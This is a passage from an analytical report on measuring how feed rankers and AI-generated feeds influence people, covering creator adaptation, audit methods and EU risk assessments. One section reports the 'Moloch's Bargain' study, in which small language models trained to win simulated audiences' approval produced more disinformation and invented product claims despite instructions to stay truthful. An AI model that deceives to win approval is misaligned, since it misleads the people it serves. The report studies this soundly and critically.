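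One remedy is to divide users by friendship instead of by town, but a list of Facebook friends includes people who never influence each other and omits some who do. Taylor and Eckles warn that using the wrong network can bias the result even in a randomised experiment. Choi offers margins of error that remain valid when the network is inaccurate, though they may be wide. The main version of this method assumes that a treatment never pushes anyone in the wrong direction, which is reasonable for deworming but doubtful for a ranker that moves some people left and others right. A second version drops this assumption but answers a more limited question. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, provide tests of whether effects spread at all within one connected network, which is easier than estimating their total.

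Assigning rankers by town can measure effects on creators only if the towns match the creators' audiences. A local newspaper might adapt if all of its readers got a new ranker, but a national party won't rewrite its posts because 100 towns out of 200 got one. Assigning rankers by country or language community would work better for parties, but there are few to compare, and an election or a scandal in one could easily hide the ranker's effect.

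### Randomising what creators are rewarded for

A platform could test the selection argument more directly by changing the rewards. It could choose creators at random, rank their angry posts lower in everyone's feeds for six months, and compare what they post with what other creators post. Taylor and Eckles describe a milder experiment of this kind, in which Facebook varied the prominence of the comment controls under people's posts to affect how much feedback those people got. A platform can also change the type of feedback. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews research on replacing likes with a signal of trust, which encourages people to share less misinformation.

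Any test that gives some creators more views takes views from the others, because viewers have limited time. Suppose every creator normally gets 100 views, and a boost gives half of them 110 and leaves the other half with 90. The experiment would show a gain of 20 views, but boosting everyone would leave each creator with 100. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) explains that assigning viewers to groups instead of creators doesn't avoid this kind of interference. If the platform limits each creator's exposure, views from one group leave fewer for the other. Symbiosis bias also affects the comparison.

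Creators may also take a long time to notice. Suppose the platform cuts the views of angry posts by 10%, and views vary so much that their standard deviation equals their average. A creator would need about 800 angry posts and 800 calm ones before the difference in average views was twice its standard error, which would take more than four years at one post a day. Creators who watch each other's posts would learn faster, but then creators in the comparison group might copy those in the treated group, which would shrink the measured effect.

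*Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reports this kind of delay at Kwai, a video platform with more than 10 million creators. Kwai set aside 2% of exposures for a system that finds viewers for creators' new videos. The engineers wanted to know whether this would increase the number of active creators, but activity rises so gradually that they could hardly detect an increase in a single experiment.

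### Comparing supply before and after a change

When a platform announces a new ranking rule, outsiders can compare what creators posted before and after it. This comparison captures the response of all creators at once, including those who join or quit, but it is hard to know what they would have posted without the change.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) forecasts the political share of posts from earlier trends, seasonal patterns and related data, then compares the forecast with what happened. After Facebook began favouring friends and family in June 2016, the political share didn't change significantly for two years. It then rose to as much as 9.1% above the forecast after four years. The paper concludes that Facebook's change led pages to produce more political content.

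The timing makes that conclusion doubtful. The increase began around mid-2018, a few months after Facebook's next big ranking change, and the four-year mark fell during a pandemic and a presidential campaign. Creators could have taken two years to adapt, but a forecast from data before June 2016 can't be used to separate slow adaptation from everything else that happened in those years.

Comparing one kind of content with a sample of all content helps show whether a change is specific to that kind. TikTok announced in February 2023 that it would pay creators for videos longer than a minute, and long conspiracy videos became more common. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) also sampled 10,000 videos of any kind from before and after the payments began. The share of these videos that were about conspiracies was stable, so creators in general had probably started making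 longer videos. A study that looked only at conspiracy videos might have blamed the payments for spreading conspiracy theories.

Evaluators can also compare the same creators' posts on another platform. Suppose the share of political parties' posts that are angry rises from 50% to 60% on the platform that changed its ranker, and from 50% to 56% on one that didn't. The ranker's estimated effect is 10 − 6 = 4 percentage points. This estimate will be too low if parties write for the first platform and paste the same posts into the second. The comparison also fails if the second platform changes its own ranker without announcing it.

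X's decision in July 2026 to give more weight to replies on friends' posts would be a good case to study. If the selection argument is right, strangers' posts designed to provoke replies should become rarer over the following months. Researchers should measure what accounts post as well as what appears in feeds, because X could have cut ragebait in feeds immediately without any creator changing their behaviour.

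### Taste, older media and ranking

People liked scandal and outrage long before feed rankers existed, and creators have always adapted to what sells. Törnberg himself describes Franklin Roosevelt as a politician suited to radio, and television as a medium that favoured image and personality. Taste also affects engagement on social networks without ranking algorithms, where a user's lower-quality news posts get more engagement on average than their higher-quality ones.

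This is a good reason not to attribute all sensational content to ranking. But a rater wants to know how much a ranker adds to existing demand, and evidence from older media can't show that. Suppose angry posts get 12 replies per 1,000 views and calm posts get 6. If a chronological feed gives each post 1,000 views, anger doubles a creator's replies. If a ranker instead gives each angry post 2,000 views and leaves calm posts at 1,000, an angry post gets 24 replies, four times as many as a calm one. One doubling comes from the audience's taste and the other from ranking.

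Real data rarely separate the effect of a post's rank from the effect of its appeal so neatly, because the ranker gives angry posts more views when it predicts that people will react to them. Researchers need posts that differ in rank for a reason unrelated to their appeal. Moehring found such a reason in Reddit's published code, where a discontinuity in the ranking formula helps isolate the effect of a post's position. In principle, two nearly identical posts can fall on opposite sides of the discontinuity, and any large difference in their engagement should come from rank. This method measures how ranking changes the reward for a post, but not how authors later respond to that change.

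The most convincing evidence that a ranking change led parties to post more attacks would come from a change that the platform later reversed. If parties posted more attacks after the platform raised the weight on replies and fewer after it lowered the weight, while their posts on other services stayed the same, a change in public taste would be an unlikely explanation. If the attacks continued after the weight was lowered, the result would be harder to interpret, because either public taste was the cause from the start or the parties had kept a habit they learned while attacks were rewarded.

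## Rating feeds that generate their own content

A generated feed is one in which AI makes some or all of the items. A creator who adapts to a ranker has to notice what it ranks highly, guess why, and make something new. If a platform trains a generator (an AI model that makes text, images or video) on users' reactions, the content can adapt without any creator.

In the toy case with three posts and a reply weight of 10, the parking argument came first with a score of 1.10. A ranker can only choose among posts that already exist, but a generator could try to make a new video, perhaps about a dog owner quarrelling over a parking space, that gets as many clicks as the dog photo, as many replies as the argument and as many long watches as the repair video. If it succeeded, the video would score 0.30 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.60.

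The 1.60 is only a prediction, and probably too high. The model learned from posts that people made, so its predictions are less accurate for unusual items, and a generator that searches for high predicted scores will often find items that the model overrates. The next retraining on real reactions should correct some of these errors.

### Who is still involved

People use "AI feed" for at least four arrangements, and each leaves different people between the ranking signal and the viewer:

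| Arrangement | Human intermediaries | Closest example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users upload AI-made items to an ordinary feed | Uploader and viewer | TikTok, YouTube Shorts |
| A feed accepts only AI-made items | The person who prompts and posts, and the viewer | Meta's Vibes |
| The platform puts its own items into an ordinary feed | Viewer, and perhaps an employee or advertiser who approves the item | Adverts made with Meta's tools |
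| The platform makes an item for one user from that user's data | Viewer | Meta's Muse Image, in part |

Vibes has human creators, although it sounds like the most automated of the four feeds. According to Meta, people make the videos with its assistant, choose whether to post them, and can remix one another's work. An ordinary feed can have less human involvement. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* examines 354 TikTok accounts that automate both making and posting content. Their roughly 43,000 posts, most of them AI-made, got 4.5 billion views. Someone set up each account and can drop a subject that gets no views, but may never look at most of the posts. A rater should therefore ask who decides to create each item, which matters more than whether AI made it.

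When a platform makes the items itself, it doesn't need an outside creator's agreement. Meta's personal assistant, Muse, comes close to this. Since November 2026, users have been able to turn their Muse avatar into a dancing video and share it on Instagram or Facebook, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*. These videos count as uploads because the user still taps the share button. If Meta began posting them without asking users, the feed would move to the third row of the table.

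When a feed generates an item for a single user, nobody else sees it. Some of the technology for this already exists. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* describes an image model that draws on Instagram for social context, but Muse Image makes pictures that people request, while a feed would supply them unasked. Such a feed would be very hard to audit. If a false claim about polling times appears only in one person's feed, journalists won't come across it and friends won't correct it in the comments.

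"Generative recommenders" rank existing items, despite their name. They are built like language models, but instead of writing the next word, they write a code that identifies the next item in a catalogue. They can't show a video that nobody has posted, so a rater should treat them as ordinary rankers. The same goes for language models that help a platform to understand its users. Meta tried this in an early Instagram pilot and reported 1% more conversions (actions that advertisers want, such as purchases) inside advertisers' apps, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. A rater can distinguish a generative recommender from a system that generates content by checking whether the model outputs an item's identifier or the item itself.

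### What companies have launched

OpenAI's Sora app, a feed of short AI-made videos, has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice now at the top of OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the app in September 2025 to compete for the attention and advertising money that short videos attract, and announced its closure on 24 March 2026.

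OpenAI at first gave no official reason for shutting down its Sora social app, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) reported that Sora used too much computing power. The Information's October article, *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, likewise describes Sora as one of several server-intensive "side projects" that the company cut, and its headline suggests that Sora may come back.

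Vibes, Meta's feed of AI-generated videos, still appears to be running. Meta launched it inside the Meta AI app in September 2025 and was testing a separate app in Brazil and Mexico by February 2026, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. Meta said people had made three times as much content in the Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today called that comparison misleading because Vibes did not exist a year earlier and there was no simple way to make AI videos then. In August 2026, Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* still listed the Vibes app among Meta's experiments. The article mainly covers Pocket, a newer experiment with a feed of small games that users make by typing a prompt.

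Automated advertising operates on a much larger scale. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that nine million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making adverts, TheWrap reports. He said Meta was also introducing tools to help advertisers use performance data to decide on their next adverts. This lets clicks influence new content more directly, although an advertiser still chooses the product and the budget. Meta also credited its ad models and AI-driven understanding of users with an 8.3% rise in clicks on Facebook adverts. That rise seems to come mostly from better choices about which adverts to show, so it doesn't measure how well the generated ones work.

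### Measuring the AI-made share

Estimates of the share of AI-made content in feeds vary widely. Kapwing staff opened a new TikTok account for *The TikTok AI Slop Report* and judged the first 500 videos by eye. They classed 294, or 59%, as slop, a common word for careless, low-quality AI content. The same test on YouTube Shorts gave 21%. But Search Engine Journal cites a peer-reviewed study in which researchers could identify only 5.3% of more than 1,000 biomedical videos on YouTube and TikTok as AI-made.

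Subject matter explains some of the gap. In Kapwing's wider sample of 10,742 TikTok videos, the share was 57.4% for children's videos and 1.3% for fashion. The definition also matters, because Kapwing counted videos with obvious AI visuals and low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voiceovers. It would therefore have missed a convincing AI video but included some clips of real footage.

The 59% also comes from a single account with no history on the platform. If a person pauses over a strange video to decide whether it is AI, the ranker may count the pause as interest and show them more like it. Kapwing sells video-editing tools, and one of its subheadings reads "one in three" above the paragraph that reports 59%. The figure is decent evidence that a new user can see a lot of AI video on TikTok, but poor evidence of what the average user sees.

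In June 2025, the European nonprofit AI Forensics examined the top 30 TikTok search results for hashtags such as #health and #history and found AI imagery in about a quarter of them. This measures search results rather than the feed. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives a similar figure, 24%, for the share of TikTok misinformation posts with AI-made elements, but this doesn't measure how common AI content is in the rest of the feed.

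Platforms' own labels would take less work to use, but they miss most AI content. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, uploaded 516 AI-made posts to five platforms in late 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. When Indicator repeated the audit in 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved, though gaps remained. A rater with access to the platform should draw views at random from many accounts and have people check them for AI content. If 20% of all views were of AI content, a sample of 500 would give a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, not counting error from AI content the checkers fail to recognise.

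### Training a model to win an audience

All these counts cover AI content in general, most of which probably comes from people using ordinary tools. A generator that learns directly from an audience could behave quite differently. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win approval for sales pitches, candidates' campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories.

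For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by the language model gpt-4o-mini with a different biography, read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. In one method, the researchers trained the model on the message the majority preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In another, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts.

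They then tested the trained models against the original versions on 1,024 new examples per task, and used a larger language model, gpt-4o, to look for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, where 50% would mean no improvement:

| Task and model | Contests won by the trained model | Type of deception | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
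| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also rose for both models.

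The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate fell in the same task, so winning over this audience didn't require more falsehood. The abstract also wrongly pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in the election task with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

Some of the errors don't look like tactics either. One news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. It is hard to see why 80 would attract more readers. But in a sales pitch, the model invented a "soft and flexible silicone material" for a watch case, which could well help to sell it.

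The simulated audience could not catch the invention because it saw only the two pitches, not the original product description. Real buyers would find out when the case arrived, and some would leave bad reviews. Simulated people also never tire of a style they see repeatedly, and they have to choose one of the two messages, while real people can scroll past both. The experiment therefore probably overstates the reward for lies that people can easily discover, but it may be a better guide to claims that almost nobody checks.

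El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. They ran no such test for the social media posts, where Qwen's disinformation rose most. The training also rewarded whatever most of the 20 simulated people liked, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a model learned to please each person separately.

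A platform could test that in the field with three randomly chosen groups of users. The first would get human posts chosen by the usual ranker, the second items from a generator that never updates, and the third items from a generator that keeps learning from that group's reactions. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of generated content, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the learning. The generators would need separate training data, for the same reason that the models in a holdout do.

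### Scoring the new feed

Suppose the video feed with 80 million ranked hours a day starts making some items for each user. Each item exists only in the response to that user's request, so the system publishes nothing that anyone else can see. These are the scores under the frameworks used earlier:

| Measure | Ranking only | Ranking and generating |
|---|---|---|
| Reavis's autonomy scale | Level 0 | Level 0 |
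| CBRA (out of 81) | 9 | 9, or 18 if permission rises to 2 |
| Degree of Autonomy (out of 38) | 15.2 | 15.4 to 17.2 |
| TrustX ARC | Top tier | Top tier |
| Ranked hours a day | 80 million | 80 million |
| Items the system can show | Anything people have posted | Anything the model can make |
| Time for new content to reflect users' reactions | Weeks or months | As little as one retraining |

The generator counts as one more tool, so it raises the Degree of Autonomy score by 0.2 if the rater treats it as read-only and internal, or by 2.0 if the rater treats its effects as irreversible. The feed stays in the middle tier either way. ARC can't go any higher. A platform could keep the ranker's own score unchanged by running the generator as a separate service, but if the same reactions train both, the rater should score them as one system.

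A feed that generates items for one user can work without the permission to post that a public bot needs, so the arrangement that involves the fewest people may also need the fewest permissions.

Selection bits aren't enough to measure the wider range of items. A platform that generates 100 drafts and shows the best one applies log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, about the same as X's ranker when it cuts 3,000 posts to 35. But if the generator has already been trained to produce winning drafts, the platform can generate a single draft, apply no selection, and still show something very different from the baseline feed. Measuring divergence by topic would detect some of that difference, as would asking users to rate generated and human items without telling them which is which.

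A generator can also speed up the feedback loop. With a loop gain of 0.8, a change reaches 90% of its final size after ten further cycles. If creators need a month to respond to what the ranker rewards, that takes ten months, but a generator that updates every day could do it in ten days. A company that reviews its feed once a quarter would see the change from creators while it was still growing, but would probably notice the change from a generator only after it had levelled off.

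The gain may also be higher. In the cycling example, the feed ended up with 14 cycling posts a day, which is possible only if people have posted 14 that the user hasn't seen. A generator removes the limit that a shortage of posts puts on a ranker's loop.

### Reasons to expect less

Users may not want generated feeds. iAfrica reports that Sora's downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in February 2026. Downloads measure how many new users arrived, not how many existing users stayed, but a drop of two thirds in three months doesn't suggest strong demand.

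According to LBC's *Snapchat joins YouTube, LinkedIn and Substack in fight against ‘AI slop’* (2026), Snap announced on 31 July 2026 that Spotlight, Snapchat's video feed, would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos. Snap called such videos low-quality, repetitive and not what users typically want. LinkedIn added a button for reporting posts that look like slop. The Decoder's *Snap and LinkedIn are fighting back* points out that people can misuse the button and have to recognise slop before they can report it.

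Snap's decision is also a reason to doubt that users' dislike of AI videos will be enough to keep them out of feeds. If people reliably scrolled past these videos, an engagement ranker should already have ranked them low, and Snap wouldn't have needed a rule. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand slop, criticises platforms for leaving users to filter it out, because every like or share leads the ranker to show more, and bots may add their own likes. The same platforms pay creators for popular videos, including AI-made ones.

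Generated items may also be no more persuasive than well-chosen human ones. If the appeal of human posts follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 posts will, on average, be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If generated items vary just as much but are one standard deviation less appealing on average, the best of 1,000 drafts will average only about 2.2 above that same mean. The platform gets human posts for free, but it would need to generate roughly 50,000 drafts to match the best of them. Generating that many would be far too expensive for video, though perhaps not for headlines or short adverts.

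Training could close the gap by raising the average, but the gains in *Moloch's Bargain* are small. The trained models won at most 57.5% of their contests. If an audience judges consistently, the better of two drafts beats a third draft two times out of three, so making a second draft and keeping the better one would have helped more than one round of training did. *Moloch's Bargain* also compared AI messages only with other AI messages, not with the best of a thousand human posts. But a platform pays for training once and benefits on every later item, and it can train again the next day on the latest reactions.

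This counterview is fairly convincing for today's AI video feeds, which are small, expensive to run and full of clips that people prompted themselves. It is weaker for advertising, where text and images are cheap to generate, platforms can measure results precisely, and millions of businesses already use generative tools.

### When to rate again

Many companies review a system when its permissions change, which would miss most of the changes that matter for a generated feed. A rater should agree with the platform in advance that any of these events will trigger a new rating:

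- Users' reactions start to train the generator, or data on performance starts to shape its prompts. This is the most important trigger, because the app can look exactly the same afterwards.
- The platform starts adding its own items to a feed that used to contain only people's posts.
- An approval step disappears, for example when an advertiser agrees to a budget instead of to each advert, or when an avatar video goes out without the user tapping "share".
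- The generator gains access to a new kind of personal data, such as browsing history, private messages or photos of friends.
- Items become unique to each viewer, so that outsiders can no longer find them by searching or by comparing accounts. The platform should then keep copies that auditors can sample.
- The AI-made share of views doubles, or passes a level set in advance, such as 10%. The rater should use checked samples for this, since a change in labelling could move the official figure without any change in the feed.
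- The time between a reaction and a new item that reflects it falls sharply, say from a month to a day.
- The cost of generation falls enough for the platform to make many drafts for every item it shows. A cheaper model could do this overnight, and it would also weaken the main reason that OpenAI reportedly had for closing Sora.

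## Combining the measures into a rating

A rater may have up to four figures for a feed: its audience in ranked hours, its selection in bits, its loop gain and, if available, an effect measured in an experiment. These figures have different units and can produce different rankings of the same feeds, so the rater needs to know what each is useful for before combining them.

### Comparing the three proxies

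Audience size, optimisation pressure and loop strength are all proxies for influence. This is how they do on five tests:

| Test | Audience size | Optimisation pressure | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it track measured effects? | Weakly. It roughly limits how many people a ranker reaches directly, but not how much each one changes | Partly. Changing what a ranker favours has shifted attitudes in some experiments, but bits alone don't show the direction | Unknown. The large experiments measured effects on users but not loop gains |
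| Does it separate systems? | It separates small from large, but not two large feeds | Yes, if the rater starts from the same stage in both and knows the objectives | In principle, but errors matter most near a gain of 1, where the differences are largest |
| Can an outsider obtain it? | Mostly. Platforms publish user numbers but rarely hours | Partly, from published code, test accounts and surveys of users | Only the part that comes from each user's own history |
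| How quickly does it change? | Over months | Overnight, if the platform edits a weight | With each change to the model or retraining schedule, and slowly as habits change |
| Can a platform game it? | A little, through the definition of an active user | Easily, by moving selection to a stage the rater doesn't count | Easily, with a short test or a model that all groups share |

None of the three measures has a good record of predicting effects. Facebook has a much larger audience than X, but switching between ranked and chronological feeds measurably changed political opinions only on X. This is weak evidence against audience size as a predictor, because the experiments took place in different years with different kinds of participants, but there is little evidence for it either.

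Optimisation pressure can change quickly. Facebook once counted emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as heavily as likes. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, report that critics blamed this weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content, and that users saw less problematic content after Facebook reversed it. A rating made before the reversal would have been wrong the next day, even though the audience was the same.

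Pressure is also easy to understate. A ranker that cuts 3,000 posts to 35 applies 6.4 bits of selection. The platform could move most of that cut into the step that gathers candidates and report only the final stage, which would pick 35 posts out of 100. The reported figure would then fall to 1.5 bits, even though users would see the same feed.

The best proxy depends on how much the systems differ. Public recommender systems have from a few thousand to a few billion users, a range of about a million to one. The loop multiplier, 1/(1 − g), only rises from 1 to 20 as the gain g rises from 0 to 0.95. When a rater has to sort hundreds of services of all sizes, audience is the best single proxy because differences in audience will usually outweigh all other differences.

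That stops being true among the largest platforms. The EU's threshold for a very large platform is about a tenth of the population, so the EU audiences of two platforms above it can differ by a factor of roughly ten at most. Differences in loop strength or in the effect per person could easily reverse an order based on size. For these platforms, optimisation pressure is probably the most useful proxy because outsiders can get at least some evidence on it, but the rater also needs to know the objective. Loop strength is too hard to measure to be a good basis for ranking platforms. It is more useful for deciding how long an experiment should run and how soon to repeat the rating.

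### An example with three systems

If a rater has an estimate of the effect per person, the obvious way to combine the measures is to multiply them:

total effect = N × e × 1/(1 − g)

N is the audience, e is the average effect per person in the first cycle of the loop, and g is the loop gain. Suppose the effect is extra signatures on petitions, compared with a newest-first feed. These numbers are invented:

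| | System A | System B | System C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience (N) | 500 million | 50 million | 5 million | A, B, C |
| Selection bits | 8 | 4 | 6 | A, C, B |
| Loop gain (g) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | C, B, A |
| Effect per person (e) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | C, B, A |
| Total effect | 625,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,000,000 | B, C, A |

B gains 50 million × 0.01 = 500,000 signatures in the first cycle, and 500,000 ÷ 0.4 = 1,250,000 in total. B ranks first although it has neither the largest audience nor the strongest loop. A also gains 500,000 in the first cycle, so B's lead over A comes entirely from the loop.

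Selection bits give yet another order, with A first and B last. The formula leaves them out because any effect they have on people is already in e. If a ranker that selects more strongly changes people more, an experiment measuring e would include that change, and multiplying by bits would count it twice.

The order depends heavily on C's loop gain. If the rater knows only that it lies between 0.8 and 0.95, C's total could be anywhere from 500,000 to 2,000,000:

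- If g is below 0.84, C comes last.
- If g is between 0.84 and 0.92, C comes second.
- If g is above 0.92, C comes first.

The rater can't put the three systems in order without a better estimate of g.

The example shows only that proxies can disagree. With other invented numbers, they would all have agreed. Nobody has measured all these quantities for enough real feeds to say how often they agree in practice.

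### Errors in the product

The easiest mistake is to count the loop twice. The formula needs the effect from the first cycle, but most experiments last for weeks, and by then some of the looping has already happened. If e comes from an experiment that ran for n further cycles, the correct multiplier is smaller:

remaining multiplier = 1/(1 − gⁿ⁺¹)

This follows from the sum for loop gain. After n further cycles the effect has reached (1 − gⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − g) times its first size, and it will end at 1/(1 − g) times that size. The remaining multiplier is the second divided by the first. For the three systems, the correction changes the result a great deal:

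| System | Total if e is from the first cycle | Total if e is from ten cycles later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 625,000 | 500,000 |
| B | 1,250,000 | 502,000 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 146,000 |

A and B are now nearly equal and C is far behind. When the groups share one model, symbiosis bias removes part of the loop from the measured effect, so real experiments often fall between the two columns. A rater who can't find out how the groups were trained should calculate both totals and report them as a range.

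The gain also has to describe the same outcome as the effect. If extra signatures don't lead to further signatures, the multiplier for signatures is 1, whatever the gain for posts.

Effects can also differ in sign. Because e is a net figure, a ranker that moved equal numbers of people in opposite directions would have a total of 0, so the rater should report gains and losses separately where the data allow it.

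Effects of different kinds can't be added into one total, because there is no way to convert between a signature, a minute of viewing and a degree of warmth towards another party. A feed that affects all three needs three estimates.

Finally, none of these totals measures harm. If A's 625,000 people booked a cancer screening and C's million people started skipping meals, C would be far worse, even if its total were only 50,000. Multiplying the product by a severity score would give a number that looks exact but doesn't mean much, because a harm scored 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one scored 2, whereas 4 million people is twice 2 million.

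### A staged procedure

Measuring everything for every system would be very expensive, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest evidence. Meßmer and Degeling propose a four-step audit for the Digital Services Act: plan, define scenarios, measure and evaluate. It doesn't combine scores or grade severity, but its scenarios fit well into a longer procedure:

1. **Screen by audience.** Use ranked hours where possible, and the share of the people affected by a particular decision as well as the total. Meßmer and Degeling point out that size isn't the only thing that determines a recommender's impact, so a small service should still go on to the next stage if it serves a vulnerable group or draws serious complaints.
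2. **Inspect the objective and the loop.** Find out which reactions the ranker rewards, over what period, how often it retrains, and which metric the company uses to choose between versions. This stage needs documents and interviews more than experiments.
3. **Test effects.** First turn each concern into a scenario that names the person affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. One of Meßmer and Degeling's examples is a young adult in a personal crisis whose timeline contains too much content about self-harm. "Bad for well-being" is too vague to test, but a rater could test this scenario with volunteers or test accounts. The loop's cycle time should determine how long the test lasts.
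4. **Assess severity separately.** Ask how bad the effect is for one affected person, how long it lasts and whether the person can reverse it. Leave out the number of people, because N already includes it. The people who grade severity should ideally not know the audience figure, since it is hard to call anything minor after hearing that it affects a billion people.
5. **Report ranges.** Give the lowest and highest plausible totals, the baseline feed, the severity grade and the main source of uncertainty.

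If B's effect per person is between 0.006 and 0.014 and its gain is between 0.5 and 0.7, its total is between 600,000 and about 2.3 million signatures. A's 625,000 lies inside that range, so the rater shouldn't claim that B has more influence than A. The range is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that both estimates could be wrong in the same direction, but it is safer than a single figure of 1,250,000.

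A rater can stop early if they say they have done so. A result such as "large audience, objective unknown, effects untested" is acceptable, and it is more useful than a score of 3 out of 5 that doesn't show which parts are guesses.

### Joining the result to a permission-based rating

A permission-based rating and an influence estimate answer different questions, and an organisation may need both. Averaging them is a bad idea. Suppose it scores each from 1 to 5:

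| System | Permissions | Influence | Average | Controls that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranker for a large platform | 1 | 5 | 3 | Live experiments, limits on the objective, long-term holdouts |
| Payroll agent for a firm of 40 people | 5 | 1 | 3 | Narrower access, approval of payments, backups |
| Travel assistant that books hotels | 3 | 3 | 3 | Some of each |

All three systems average 3, but the payroll agent and the feed ranker need almost opposite controls. Removing the payroll agent's write access would make it much safer, but the feed ranker has hardly any access to remove. Multiplying the scores is even worse, because those two systems each get 5 out of 25 and the travel assistant gets 9.

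A better rule is to keep both scores, use the higher one to set the level of scrutiny, and choose controls for each score separately. The feed ranker and the payroll agent would both get close attention, but from different people. The severity grade should be kept alongside the two scores, since a feed that persuades five million people to read more poetry has a lot of influence but probably needs only occasional monitoring.

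If the higher score decides the rating, too many systems can end up in the top level, as happened with TrustX ARC. Wide steps on the influence scale reduce this problem. If level 4 covers 100,000 to a million people affected and level 5 covers more than a million, A is at level 4 and B, on its central estimate, is at level 5. C's range spans both levels, so the rater should write "4 to 5". The cut-offs are arbitrary, but they at least separate a village library's website from a large social network.

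Human approval should lower only the permission score. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites research on algorithmic decisions in which human overseers intervened correctly only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals first. That research wasn't about feeds, so the figure may not apply to them. If a platform's reviewers do reduce the ranker's influence, an experiment run with the reviewers in place will show a smaller effect, so the rater doesn't need to assume one.

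The two scores also affect each other. If a platform lets its ranker send push notifications, the permission score rises, and the audience and the effect per person probably rise too. A change in permissions is therefore a reason to estimate influence again.

### What published risk assessments omit

Companies hold most of the evidence needed for this procedure. The Digital Services Act makes some of it available to outsiders by requiring very large platforms to assess their systemic risks every year, pay for an outside audit and give researchers access to data.

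The assessments are long but contain few of the numbers a rater needs. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), from ECNL, a civil society group in The Hague, reviewed reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights "Medium" without explaining how it had judged severity or likelihood. X sorts risks into three tiers but doesn't publish the cut-offs. The platforms shared no information about algorithms other than those used for moderation, although the Act requires them to consider how their recommender systems affect risk.

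The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) found no baseline metrics, amplification rates or counterfactual analysis in the reports published in November 2025. Without those, a rater can't estimate e or g.

Some reported numbers are easy to misread. According to ECNL, X reported that users appealed about 2% of its "restricted reach" labels, which limit a post's visibility, and that 1% of those appeals succeeded. For every 10,000 labels, that is about 200 appeals and two reversals. X took this to mean that the labels were about 99% accurate, but the 99% describes only the 200 labels that users appealed. The accuracy of the other 9,800 is unknown.

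Companies have much better data than this. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's assessments with internal documents released in American lawsuits. The assessments list safeguards such as screen-time tools and reminders to take a break. The internal documents show that often fewer than 2% of minors used them, and that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would ignore an optional break feature. TikTok's managers initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. Much of this material comes from the plaintiffs' filings and most of it concerns American teenagers, so it may not be representative. But it shows that the companies measured whether their safeguards worked and left the results out of their public reports.

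Platforms may also have measured the effects of ranking. The Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children* describes a reported TikTok experiment, on 15 million American users, with changes to the algorithm meant to stop people from repeatedly seeing videos on subjects such as loneliness and extreme dieting. The two senators asked TikTok for the results. If TikTok split those users evenly, the experiment could have reliably detected an effect as small as about 0.0015 standard deviations on anything the app logs, such as time spent. That is roughly a twentieth of the shift that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found in its surveys.

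The newest assessments began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that companies now treat generative AI as part of nearly every risk, while most called it an emerging threat a year earlier. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. It isn't clear how much of the platform's AI content that covers, and the count doesn't show what share of views those videos got.

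### Audits and enforcement

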